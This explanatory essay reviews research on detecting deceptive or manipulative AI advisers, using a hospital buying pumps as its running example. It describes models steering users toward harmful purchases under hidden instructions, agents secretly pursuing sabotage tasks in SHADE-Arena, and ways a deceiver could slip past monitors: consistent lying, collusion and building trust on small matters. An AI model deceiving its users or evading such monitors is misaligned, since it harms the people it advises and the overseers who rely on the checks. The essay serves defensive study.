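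This result warrants caution. The explanations came from GPT-3, an early language model, and the researchers kept only the better ones to study deception at its best. At least one label in the paper also looks wrong. The trivia example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so an experiment that used this item would have counted a correction as a successful deception. That would not affect the result for headlines.

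Developers can also make models more persuasive on purpose. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites work on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which prompting and further training made a model more persuasive, but sometimes less accurate. A supplier that trained its adviser on completed sales could also end up with a more persuasive and less accurate model, without asking it to say anything false.

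### Advice with no hostile aim

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict these findings, but neither included an adviser working against the person it advised. In one, AI advice had no detectable effect on what people did with money. In the other, AI advisers protected people from fraud better than human advisers did.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would divide the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers told participants that the money was real and that the winner's decision would be carried out. Some participants decided alone, some after a live text chat with another participant, and some after a chat with ChatGPT. The average donation was £30.4 without advice, £28.3 with human advice and £25.8 with AI advice, but these differences could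 easily have arisen by chance.

The study's 572 participants included the human advisers, and only about 420 people decided on a donation. Going by the published margins of error, AI advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by at most about £1.

More importantly, the AI had nothing to gain. Its instructions described the lottery and told it to stay on the subject, but gave it no goal. It tended to go along with the person it was advising, endorsing their plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged only £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. An adviser that adopts each person's view is unlikely to move the average donation. The hospital can't tell from this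 result what would happen if the adviser had orders to move it.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, gave people and AI models the same job of advising an investor. Seven models held 3,360 conversations, and 1,201 people provided the comparison. The investments ranged from a government bond fund to frauds, some of which promised mathematically impossible returns. Human advisers endorsed the frauds in 13% to 14% of cases at the first consultation, and the models never did. The investor then argued back, for example by claiming to have done some research or by pointing to other people who had invested. Depending on the type of fraud, between 16% and 26% of human advisers reported that they had stopped warning the investor, compared with at most 8% for the models. (When a language model assessed the human advisers' written replies, it found fewer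 lapses than the advisers themselves had reported.)

The models endorsed none of the frauds, partly because they were cautious in general. They endorsed the legitimate low-risk funds in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 78.3% for people. But their warnings did distinguish frauds from legitimate funds, averaging about 4.6 out of 5 for the frauds and close to zero for the legitimate funds.

GPT-4o was tested in both this experiment and the one by Sabour and colleagues. It recognised fraud when it advised people without a hidden target, but talked them into harmful purchases when it had one. Its ability to recognise a bad deal therefore doesn't protect people when it is instructed to sell one, and might even help it make the sale.

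Powdthavee's results are more reassuring about the hospital's own advisers than about the supplier's. The engineers' adviser may be good at spotting an impossible claim in the supplier's brochure, and less likely than a colleague to give way when the buyer is keen. Its usefulness would depend on how visible the problem is. On medium-risk investments, where the signs were subtler, warnings from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 1.93 out of 5, while Claude's averaged 3.60. If the brochure left out last December's recall, the adviser would have no impossible claim to spot.

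### Do people notice?

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people's average accuracy at detecting other people's lies was about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. In much of this research, people could watch or listen to the speaker. Any signs of lying in a speaker's face or voice arise because lying can be stressful or take effort, which may make a person hesitate, look away or speak in a higher voice.

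An AI adviser that writes its answers has no face or voice to reveal these signs. It might take longer over a false answer, but the buyer couldn't tell this from a slow connection. Writing style may not help either. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences in length, emotional tone, reading level or subjectivity between their honest and deceptive explanations. Readers can even be unsure whether the writer is a person. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the researchers told people who chatted with a human adviser that the adviser was human, but only 64% believed it.

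Readers are left to judge the advice by its content and by what they know about the adviser. They can check whether the reasons support the conclusion, whether the figures agree with each other, and who benefits, but they don't seem to do this much unless something prompts them.

After their experiment, Sabour and colleagues invited comments on the adviser without asking directly about ulterior motives. Among people who had discussed purchases, 13.2% of those with the manipulative adviser mentioned signs of hidden influence, as did 28.9% of those whose manipulative adviser also had the list of tactics. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. For personal troubles, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, too close together to mean much. All these figures are probably underestimates, since a direct question might have brought out more suspicion. But between 76% and 87% of people with a manipulative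 adviser called it helpful.

The tactics seem to have made people more likely to notice when the adviser was selling something, but not more likely to switch to a harmful option. With about 39 people in each group, the increase in noticing from 13.2% to 28.9% is only about six people. If the result holds up, people will mainly catch the crudest manipulators, and a supplier that wants its adviser to stay in use would have reason to leave the tactics out.

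People may also judge manipulation by the wrong signs. Maier and colleagues found that the more an adviser agreed with and reassured participants, the less manipulative they considered it. The correlation was about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers. Relying on a feeling of being pushed could therefore mislead a buyer. The engineers' adviser, which objects to the buyer's favourite pump because of its failure rate, could seem more manipulative than a supplier's adviser that praises the buyer's judgement.

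People who notice that an AI is steering them may still not resist it. In an experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024), participants who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which an AI promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed the steering, and labelling the products "Sponsored" didn't significantly weaken it.

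These results cast some doubt on the cheap-talk model, in which a buyer who knows the adviser's bias corrects for it exactly. The hospital buyer knows who owns the fifth adviser, which is much like seeing a "Sponsored" label on everything it writes. If people read such labels and still follow the advice, disclosure protects the buyer less than the model implies.

### A second agent that warns the user

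If people don't notice manipulation by themselves, software could point it out as it happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that reads a conversation between a person and an AI and classifies each reply. It looks for five dark patterns, which are ways of steering users that may conflict with their interests:

- hollow flattery;
- favouring one brand;
- claiming human feelings or memories;
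- slipping in a topic the user never raised;
- encouraging something harmful.

A cartoon dog sits beside the conversation and barks when the program finds one.

The researchers tested this program with 150 people, 30 in each of five conditions. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The researchers instructed it to include a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, and participants made a choice after each of these. In one case, the assistant called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-rated alternative nearby in a single plain sentence. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative.

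The control group had no help. Two groups received a briefing on the five patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups got no briefing, but the dog barked during the conversation and asked them to reconsider what they had just read. One could dismiss the warning with a click, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

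| Condition | Manipulative replies that participants flagged | Steered choices in which they followed the AI | Classifier's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% | 27% (not shown to participants) |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% | 26% (not shown) |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% | 27% (not shown) |
| Live warning, dismissible | 4.3% | 53.7% | 23% |
| Live warning, written response required | 0.7% | 63.0% | 21% |

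The false alarm rates here are the average number of alarms on the 18 replies that had no instruction to manipulate, divided by 18.

Of the 150 participants, 120 did not flag any manipulative replies, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, all five groups gave similar answers, near the middle of the scale. But people who got dismissible warnings followed the AI's steering less often than the control group, by 18 percentage points, and no other condition differed reliably from the control group. Half of the control group (15 people) chose the hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% (4 people) of those who got dismissible warnings.

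Warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation, which is a little odd. People may have flagged few replies because someone who has just seen a warning about a reply has little reason to report it too. That can't explain the answers people gave afterwards. Perhaps the warning made them pause and look at the ratings without convincing them that anyone was trying to manipulate them. Whatever the reason, a hospital that judged its monitor by how many manipulative messages staff reported could discard a monitor that worked.

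Requiring a written response had no clear benefit, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted it would work best because it forces people to think. The group that had to write did not differ reliably from either the control group or the group that could dismiss the warning, so the experiment doesn't show that writing is harmful either. With 30 people per condition, it could detect only fairly large effects.

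The experiment measured the effect of warnings, not manipulation, because every participant talked to a manipulative assistant. The 71.7% rate of following in the control group is therefore not a measure of harm. For eight of the ten dark patterns, "following" meant accepting a suggestion, and a suggestion that comes after an empty compliment may still be good. People accepted suggestions most often after flattery (77.0%), but the study didn't measure how often they would have accepted the same suggestions without it. The hotel choice is better evidence because one option was worse on facts that participants could check.

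In the group with dismissible warnings, the program caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted dark patterns but also raised about 4.1 alarms over other replies, so nearly a third of its alarms were false by the researchers' script. Some of those replies might have been manipulative by accident, but when two of the researchers read a sample of replies, each found a dark pattern in only 2% of those meant to be harmless. The reported comparisons cover only the steered choices, so the warnings may have made people more reluctant to accept suggestions in general, including helpful ones.

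The program's agreement with the researchers' script also fell, from 92% of replies in a small trial to about 80% during the experiment. The researchers had chosen its language model from nine candidates because of its result in that trial. Some decline is expected when researchers pick the best of several candidates on a small trial, and a hospital that buys a monitor based on a vendor's test should expect it too.

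Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor could itself steer people if it can change their choices without their noticing manipulation. They want independent audits of such monitors. A monitor supplied by the pump manufacturer would not help the hospital.

### Reading the conversation from outside

Someone who isn't taking the advice may find it easier to judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. Three to five people read each transcript. The language model GPT-5-mini answered the same question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

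The transcripts came from three collections. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something unsafe or unrelated, such as clicking a suspicious link or running unexplained code. In Web of Lies, an assistant defends a wrong answer to a factual question. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out routine office work, such as booking travel, while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, such as leaking private information. Xu and colleagues removed the instructions to deceive and the AI's written reasoning from the transcripts, because leaving them in would have made the task too easy.

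| Collection | Always answering "suspicious" | People (majority) | AI | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The figures are the share of correct judgements, except in the column for always answering "suspicious", which gives the share of deceptive transcripts in each full collection. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a person who flagged everything would score well above 50%. On SHADE-Arena, both the people and the AI scored lower than they would have by flagging everything.

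People did far better on Hidden Agenda than the 54% average or the shoppers in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, few of whom noticed the manipulation. All the deceptive transcripts in Hidden Agenda came from conversations in which the original user had done what the AI secretly wanted. Even if all the readers' mistakes were missed deceptions, they still caught roughly three quarters of these cases. The readers could see the whole conversation, had no purchase to make and were asked directly about suspicious behaviour. The hospital could easily recreate these conditions by asking a colleague who isn't involved in the purchase to read the fifth adviser's messages.

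The readers may have had unintended help. Xu and colleagues made the honest Hidden Agenda transcripts by cutting off real conversations before any deception occurred and having a different language model write the rest. Readers could have noticed the change of model. They were also allowed to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI, so the "people" column doesn't reflect human judgment alone.

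The poor results on SHADE-Arena may partly reflect how the researchers labelled the transcripts. They counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent had completed its harmful side task, and as honest if it had completed only its official task. An agent that tried to leak a file and failed would count as honest, and a reader who spotted the attempt would be marked wrong. It is unclear how many such cases there were. Detection is also hard because a harmful step may look much like the routine steps around it.

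People and AI made somewhat different mistakes. On Hidden Agenda, people were better at recognising social tricks, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats. On SHADE-Arena, people caught things that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. In principle, sending each transcript to whichever was more likely to judge it correctly could work better than relying on either alone.

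The people and the AI had both reported how confident they were, so Xu and colleagues looked for a rule that would replace the AI's answer with the human one when the AI was unsure. On the deception transcripts, this did no better than using the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its confidence separated correct from incorrect judgements with an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Adjusting the confidence scores wouldn't help, since they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

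Giving people help from the AI caused other problems. In the cases where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues had it split the question into smaller ones and pass the hardest to people. This method got none of the 17 deception cases in the test right. The AI had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the adviser was deceiving the user.

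The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. Across all the study's task types, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The participants mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and were not much better at catching its mistakes. If the hospital wants its colleague to check the monitor, the colleague should judge the transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict.

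## Can a deceiver be found by comparing advisers with one another?

The hospital has five advisers' answers to the same questions, but flagging whichever adviser disagrees with the rest would often accuse the wrong one. If only the nursing adviser has noticed that a pump's alarm is too quiet, it will disagree with the others because it is right. This method would also miss a liar whenever the majority happened to favour the supplier's pump.

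Johnson and Santos (2004), in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, proposed a different comparison, between each adviser's answer and the answer expected from that adviser. An adviser that usually disagrees with the others is therefore not flagged just for disagreeing again. They noted that most earlier work on deception among software agents relied on trust built up over past dealings. Their method instead relies on correlations between agents, meaning the extent to which two agents' opinions rise and fall together. They also separated detection from analysis, so an unexpected answer is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish deception.

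### Predicting an adviser's next answer

The method that Santos, Johnson and Li developed between 2004 and 2012 has four steps:

1. Record every adviser's opinions on many past questions.
2. Work out which advisers' opinions correlate.
3. Predict each adviser's answer to a new question from the answers of its correlates.
4. Flag an answer that is much further from the prediction than usual.

For the third step, Santos and Johnson (2004), in *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems*, borrowed an algorithm from collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend goods on the strength of other customers' tastes. In their 2012 paper, Li and Santos used the version from GroupLens, a system of 1994 that predicted how a reader would rate a news article:

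predicted answer = own mean + Σ w(a − m) / Σ |w|

The own mean is the adviser's average past answer. For each correlate, a is its current answer, m is its average answer, and w is its weight, which is the correlation between its past answers and the adviser's. Weights range from −1 to 1, and the denominator sums their absolute values.

Suppose the hospital has often asked its advisers how likely a device is to need a major repair within five years, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fifth adviser's average answer is 0.5. Now the hospital asks about the supplier's new pump, and two of the other advisers correlate with the fifth:

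| | Engineers' adviser | Finance adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average past answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Answer now | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Difference from its average | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight times difference | +0.18 | +0.06 |

The finance adviser's answers have tended to fall when the fifth adviser's rose, so its low answer also points to a high one from the fifth. The bottom row adds up to 0.24. Dividing by 1.5, the sum of the weights ignoring their signs, gives 0.16, and adding the fifth adviser's own mean gives a prediction of 0.66. The fifth adviser's actual answer is 0.1. If the errors in past predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.15, this answer is very far below the prediction, by 0.56/0.15, or 3.7 standard deviations.

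Suppose the nursing adviser has the same correlates and weights, but its average answer is 0.15 because it sees few devices break. Its predicted answer is 0.31. An answer of 0.3 would raise no alarm, even though it disagrees sharply with the engineers' adviser. If the nursing adviser instead answered 0.8, it would agree exactly with the engineers' adviser but be 3.3 standard deviations from its predicted answer, so the hospital should ask why.

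This comparison only works if the other advisers answer independently. If the engineers' adviser had read the fifth adviser's figures first and answered 0.3, the prediction would fall to 0.36, and the fifth adviser's 0.1 would be only 1.7 standard deviations from it. The hospital should therefore collect all five answers before any adviser can see another's.

A more serious weakness is that the method can't detect a lie that has always been there. Suppose the fifth adviser has subtracted 0.3 from every honest opinion since its first day. Its recorded mean is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. Its correlations don't change, because subtracting the same amount from every answer doesn't affect how the answers vary. The formula predicts 0.36, the adviser says 0.36, and the deviation is zero. Online shops have a related problem with the original technique. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*,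 by Lam and Riedl, points out that unscrupulous producers may find it profitable to lie to a recommender system so that it favours their products.

To get an honest record, the hospital could use questions in which the supplier has no stake, such as how long a make of bed will last. But an adviser that resembles the engineers' adviser on beds may not resemble it on pumps. The record also has to be long, because with only ten past questions, two advisers whose answers are unrelated have about a one in twenty chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative. Using only the advisers with the strongest correlations can improve the predictions, but with five advisers there may be none whose correlation is strong enough.

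The hospital can test AI advisers faster than human ones, because it can put hundreds of old questions to them in an afternoon. But the supplier can replace the model behind the fifth adviser overnight, and the old record would then describe a model no longer in use.

### Telling a lie from a mistake or a change of mind

The fifth adviser's 0.1 would be just as unexpected if it had copied the figure from a faulty database or had been the first to hear that the supplier had redesigned the pump. A buyer who ignored every unexpected answer would learn nothing that the record didn't already suggest. Santos and Li (2010) began work on this problem with preliminary experiments on misinformation and on systems with more than one deceiver. In *Deception detection in human reasoning*, Li and Santos (2011) then proposed finding the inconsistencies in what someone has said, explaining the reasoning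 behind them, and estimating from that reasoning how likely deception is.

Their 2012 paper based three tests on its theory that deceivers reason backwards from the conclusion. Suppose the fifth adviser recommends the supplier's pump because it seldom fails, its parts are cheap and nurses find it easy to use. The paper's Correlation Network links the adviser to others whose opinions on each of these points correlate with its own. It applies the prediction method to one argument at a time and measures inconsistency, or how far the adviser has departed from its usual views.

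The Consensus Network links the adviser to others that have reached the same conclusion. If the cooperative's adviser also honestly recommends this pump, its reasons show what an honest case for the pump looks like. Li and Santos call a departure from such reasons untruthfulness, even if it involves no false statement.

They expected a deceiver's arguments to score high on one measure and low on the other. A deceiver works hardest on the arguments that seem important and makes them sound like an honest speaker's, so those arguments are inconsistent but convincing. It neglects details whose importance it hasn't noticed, so those are consistent but unconvincing. For example, the fifth adviser might carefully revise the failure rate but forget to mention repair times, which every honest supporter of the pump brings up. Random errors should not show this pattern.

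The third test checks whether the altered arguments support the conclusion. The tester uses past data to work out what each argument should be if the conclusion and the known facts were all true. If an altered argument matches this result, it supports the conclusion. There is no particular reason for an honest mistake to match.

In their fictional court case, Li and Santos represented each agent's beliefs by a Bayesian network, a diagram of statements in which the truth of one makes others more or less likely. The known facts of the case fixed four of the 16 statements. To produce the deceptive story, they added the deceiver's desired conclusion as though it were evidence and computed what else would then be true. They created 29 honest agents, 19 by slightly altering the deceiver's own network and 10 by slightly altering that of a person for whom the conclusion really was true. All the agents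 then gave honest answers in 100 training runs, each with different evidence. Li and Santos also made misinformed stories, by adding random errors, to compare with the deceptive one.

| Test | Deceptive story | Stories with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altered arguments more than 3 standard deviations from the prediction | 8 of 9 | Not reported |
| Correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
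| Altered arguments that served the conclusion | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 |

In the first test, altered arguments were much further from their predicted values than unaltered ones. The one alteration the test missed was 2.93 standard deviations from the prediction, just under the threshold, while the three arguments that the deceiver could have altered but didn't were all within 0.5. Deception was harder to detect in the second network, where no argument in the deceptive story was more than 1.6 standard deviations from what honest agents with the same conclusion said. This was partly because Li and Santos had given the deceiver and the honest speaker nearly the same beliefs.

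The correlation of −0.52 depends on just two of the twelve arguments, both details that the deceiver barely touched and that made its story less convincing. Without them, the correlation in Li and Santos's figures becomes about +0.35, which is within the range for random errors. The theory predicts that a deceiver will neglect such details, so these two are not necessarily a fluke. Still, a deceiver that had thought of two more details could have passed this test.

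The third result, 6 of 7 against 0 of 3, comes closest to showing whether the errors all help the supplier, which is what the hospital wants to know. The zero comes from one random example, though Li and Santos report that most of the others they looked at gave the same result.

The experiment is partly circular, because Li and Santos programmed the simulated deceiver to reason backwards from its conclusion. It shows that the tests can recognise backward reasoning, but not that real deceivers reason that way. Nineteen of the honest agents were also near-copies of the deceiver, which made its opinions unusually easy to predict. The hospital's other advisers are not near-copies of the fifth unless they run on the same model. The results cover only one story by one deceiver, and they don't include a false alarm rate for honest agents whose opinions had changed.

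Later work by the same group used a survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics, and 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of the same 20 hotels (Bonette, 2019, *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent*). Using data from people answers part of the objection to simulated data. But Bonette also reports that the approach is limited by the amount of data needed to measure how far a speaker has departed from past arguments.

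Language models also cast doubt on Li and Santos's argument that reasoning is harder to disguise than wording. The argument is that the deceiver would have to consider what the listener believes about the deceiver's own intentions, which takes a lot of mental effort. That may well be true of a witness under questioning, but a language model can draft a complete, honest-sounding case for the supplier's pump in seconds, including repair times, and the supplier can have it write fifty versions and choose the most natural one. This would probably weaken the third test less than the second, since a supplier gains nothing from a lie that doesn't help to sell the pump.

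### Scoring an adviser by what its answer says about the others

If the hospital has no long record of past answers, or can't trust the one it has, it could use peer prediction, which scores an adviser by how well its answer helps to predict another adviser's answer to the same question. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 to get honest feedback on matters where nobody ever learns the truth.

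Simply rewarding advisers for agreeing fails, as an example shows. Suppose the fifth adviser and the engineers' adviser each examine a different batch of every pump model on the market, and report "sound" or "faulty". Out of 100 models, both batches are sound for 75 and both are faulty for 5. For 10 models only the fifth adviser's batch is faulty, and for another 10 only the engineers' adviser's batch is faulty.

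When the fifth adviser finds a fault, the engineers' adviser also finds one in only 5 cases out of 15. If the hospital paid a pound for every match, the fifth adviser would earn the pound a third of the time by reporting the fault and two thirds of the time by saying "sound". Paying for agreement would therefore encourage it to hide faults.

Peer prediction takes into account how surprising the other answer was. The score is the natural logarithm of the chance of the engineers' answer given what the fifth adviser said, minus the logarithm of its chance beforehand:

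| Fifth adviser says | Engineers' adviser says | Chance beforehand | Chance given the fifth adviser's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 85% | 88% | +0.037 |
| Sound | Faulty | 15% | 12% | −0.243 |
| Faulty | Sound | 85% | 67% | −0.243 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 15% | 33% | +0.799 |

A match on "faulty" scores over twenty times as much as a match on "sound", because it is much less likely to happen by luck. An adviser that has found a fault scores +0.104 on average if it says so (a third of 0.799 minus two thirds of 0.243) and −0.056 if it says "sound". Honest reporting now gets the higher average score, although nobody ever finds out which pumps were really faulty.

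The same example shows why the hospital shouldn't treat one low score as a sign of lying. An honest adviser that reports a fault gets −0.243 two times out of three, while a liar that hides the fault gets a small positive score two times out of three. The honest adviser's average is reliably higher than the liar's only over many questions, and with these numbers the hospital would need scores from a few dozen faulty pumps to tell the two apart with any confidence.

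*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for research in economic theory, gives two further conditions for peer prediction to work. It mentions them because an internal reviewer rejected an attempt to use peer prediction to obtain honest grades in one of the paper's methods.

One condition is that the two advisers' findings must be related. If the fifth adviser is scored against an answer unrelated to what it knows, it does at least as well by always giving the same reply. If only the supplier's adviser, the fifth, knows about last December's recall, none of the others' answers will reflect the recall, and the fifth adviser can leave it out without lowering its score.

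The other condition is that the advisers settle on honesty. Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no adviser gains by lying as long as the others are honest. But there are usually other equilibria, and advisers in uninformative ones can score at least as well. In the example, two honest advisers average only 0.019 over all 100 models. If both always say "sound", each gets 0.037 every time, and if both always say "faulty", each gets 0.799. A scorer who noticed that the answers never varied could recalculate the chances, which would reduce both scores to zero. How advisers might coordinate on such a policy is a question about collusion, which is discussed later with groups of deceivers.

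### Peer prediction with language models

In the example, someone had to know in advance how often the two advisers' findings go together. Nobody has such figures for answers written in ordinary language, so *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses another language model to supply them. The paper calls the adviser being scored the source, the adviser whose answer is predicted the target, and the model making the prediction the expert. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is the increase in log-probability, as in the pump example, averaged over all the targets and experts.

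The expert only needs to tell whether one text makes another less surprising, which it can do without knowing the right answer or recognising a lie. Qiu and colleagues add that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't predict the answer of a person who knows more.

In their main training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The researchers instructed one copy to deceive on every question. The expert had 135 million parameters, about 60 times fewer than each participant. The participants answered questions from a collection of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, from law to medicine. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

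Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than the usual method of having a language model judge rate each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

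Another experiment used the scores to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. In each test, all the participants were the same model with different instructions. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because a capable liar can persuade a weaker judge. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it improved as the size gap widened, which surprised the researchers. If this holds for real advisers, the hospital wouldn't need a monitor as capable as the supplier's model. The monitoring would also take little computing time, since a full run over the 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 2 to 8 seconds a question.

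However, these deceivers were fairly easy to detect. They lied about everything, the questions had known right answers, and three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest. An adviser that answers 99 questions truthfully and slants the hundredth would have nearly the same average score as an honest one. The scores are also relative, so one of five advisers will always come last, even if all five are honest.

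Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty is an equilibrium under their scoring, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The first version of the proof assumes that everyone has the same expectations about how answers are related. The second allows different expectations if there are enough participants and experts, drawn from the same varied population. The formula for how many are enough includes two terms, one for how strongly one answer can bear on another and one for how far expectations differ. If these add up to 1 and there are four possible answers, about 720 participants and as many experts are sufficient to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the hospital has five advisers. Neither proof covers participants who coordinate their lies.

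More importantly, the proofs concern participants that try to score well. The fifth adviser is trying to sell a pump, and a poor score from the hospital does it no harm unless the hospital acts on it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this sort of conflict, in which language models report their own relevance and the reports determine which of them get a limited number of places. It builds on Boutilier (2011), who showed that an expert with a stake in the decision will report truthfully if it is suitably scored for accuracy and exactly compensated for what it loses by the decision. The 2026 paper adds occasional direct checks on the reports. When the compensation is only approximate, these checks make honesty more rewarding relative to a lie that would change the decision.

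For the hospital, exact compensation would mean paying the supplier as much when its pump loses as it would have earned from the sale. No hospital would agree to that. The hospital might agree to occasional direct checks, such as testing one pump in fifty itself, with a penalty in the contract if the results differ from what the adviser reported.

### Asking whether two answers come from the same source

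A language model can also compare advisers without estimating any probabilities. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked whether two answers share information about the same source, instead of which answer is better. Suppose two advisers have each summarised an independent laboratory's report on a pump. If both summaries are faithful, they will share many details that summaries of other reports wouldn't. They will share fewer if one adviser has made things up.

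This rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An adviser that only reworks what it has read can't increase the information that its answer shares with someone else's. Confident prose can impress a judge who is looking for quality, but it adds no information about the laboratory's report.

To measure the overlap, Robertson and Koyejo give pairs of answers to a language model. Some pairs come from the same source, and others are shuffled so that the sources differ. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model correctly identifies, plus the share of shuffled pairs that it correctly identifies, minus 1. If the model correctly identified 80% of the same-source pairs and 70% of the shuffled pairs, the score would be 0.5. Guessing would give 0.

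Robertson and Koyejo chose this score partly because an adviser might try to defeat it, for example by making answers artificially uniform. The standard measure of shared information has no upper limit, and they proved that under this kind of attack, the number of examples needed to certify an amount of information can grow exponentially with that amount. Their score can't exceed 1 and doesn't have this problem.

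The tests covered ten domains and four kinds of attack that kept the answers plausible. The score distinguished faithful from problematic content with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for language models acting as judges. The improvement is useful because both approaches can use the same model and differ only in the question put to it. But even at an AUROC of 0.77, the score rates the problematic case as better than the faithful one in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

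Robertson and Koyejo warn that the guarantee can fail if advisers add shared but unhelpful material. If the fifth adviser and the engineers' adviser both copy three paragraphs from the supplier's brochure, their answers will match closely, but the buyer will learn very little about the pump. A single omission is also hard to catch by comparing answers. A summary that covers everything in a forty-page report except last December's recall shares almost as much with an honest summary as a second honest summary would.

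## Can the record of an adviser's past advice expose it?

Li and Santos's method keeps a record of each adviser's opinions, so an adviser that has always lied looks consistent. A record of outcomes can expose such an adviser. If the fifth adviser has understated every failure rate since its first day, the devices it recommended will have broken more often than it predicted, and the hospital can discover this without consulting any other adviser. But outcomes take time to arrive, and a patient deceiver can exploit the delay.

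### Counting good and bad outcomes

A reputation system collects reports of how past dealings went and turns them into a rating. Online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to use one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula with a basis in statistics:

rating = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of past dealings that turned out well and badly. An adviser whose advice has turned out well seven times and badly once gets 8/10, or 0.8. Adding the 1 and 2 is equivalent to starting every adviser with one good and one bad outcome. A newcomer therefore gets 0.5, and a single success raises its rating to only 0.67.

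The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of reliability is, given the record. The rating is the average of this curve, and the curve's width shows how far off the rating could be. After seven good outcomes and one bad, there is a 7% chance that the adviser's true reliability is below 0.6. After 70 good outcomes and 10 bad, the rating is 0.87 and that chance is negligible.

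Jøsang and Ismail's system has options to count an outcome as partly good and partly bad, and to give less weight to reports from people with poor ratings. Another option reduces the weight of old outcomes by multiplying the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives.

Giving older records less weight suits AI advisers, because those records may describe a model no longer in use. But it also helps an adviser recover its reputation after a lie. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a bad outcome keeps only 12% of its original weight after twenty more outcomes.

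The formula treats lies and honest mistakes alike. A rating of 0.4 is a good reason not to rely on the finance adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser has deceived anyone.

### Earning trust on small matters

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

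The fifth adviser could do the same thing. Suppose it gives good advice on 30 small purchases, such as tubing and batteries, at £500 each. Its rating rises to 31/32, or 0.97. It then lies about the pumps, an order worth £200,000. When the hospital finds out, the rating falls to 31/33, or 0.94, which is still excellent.

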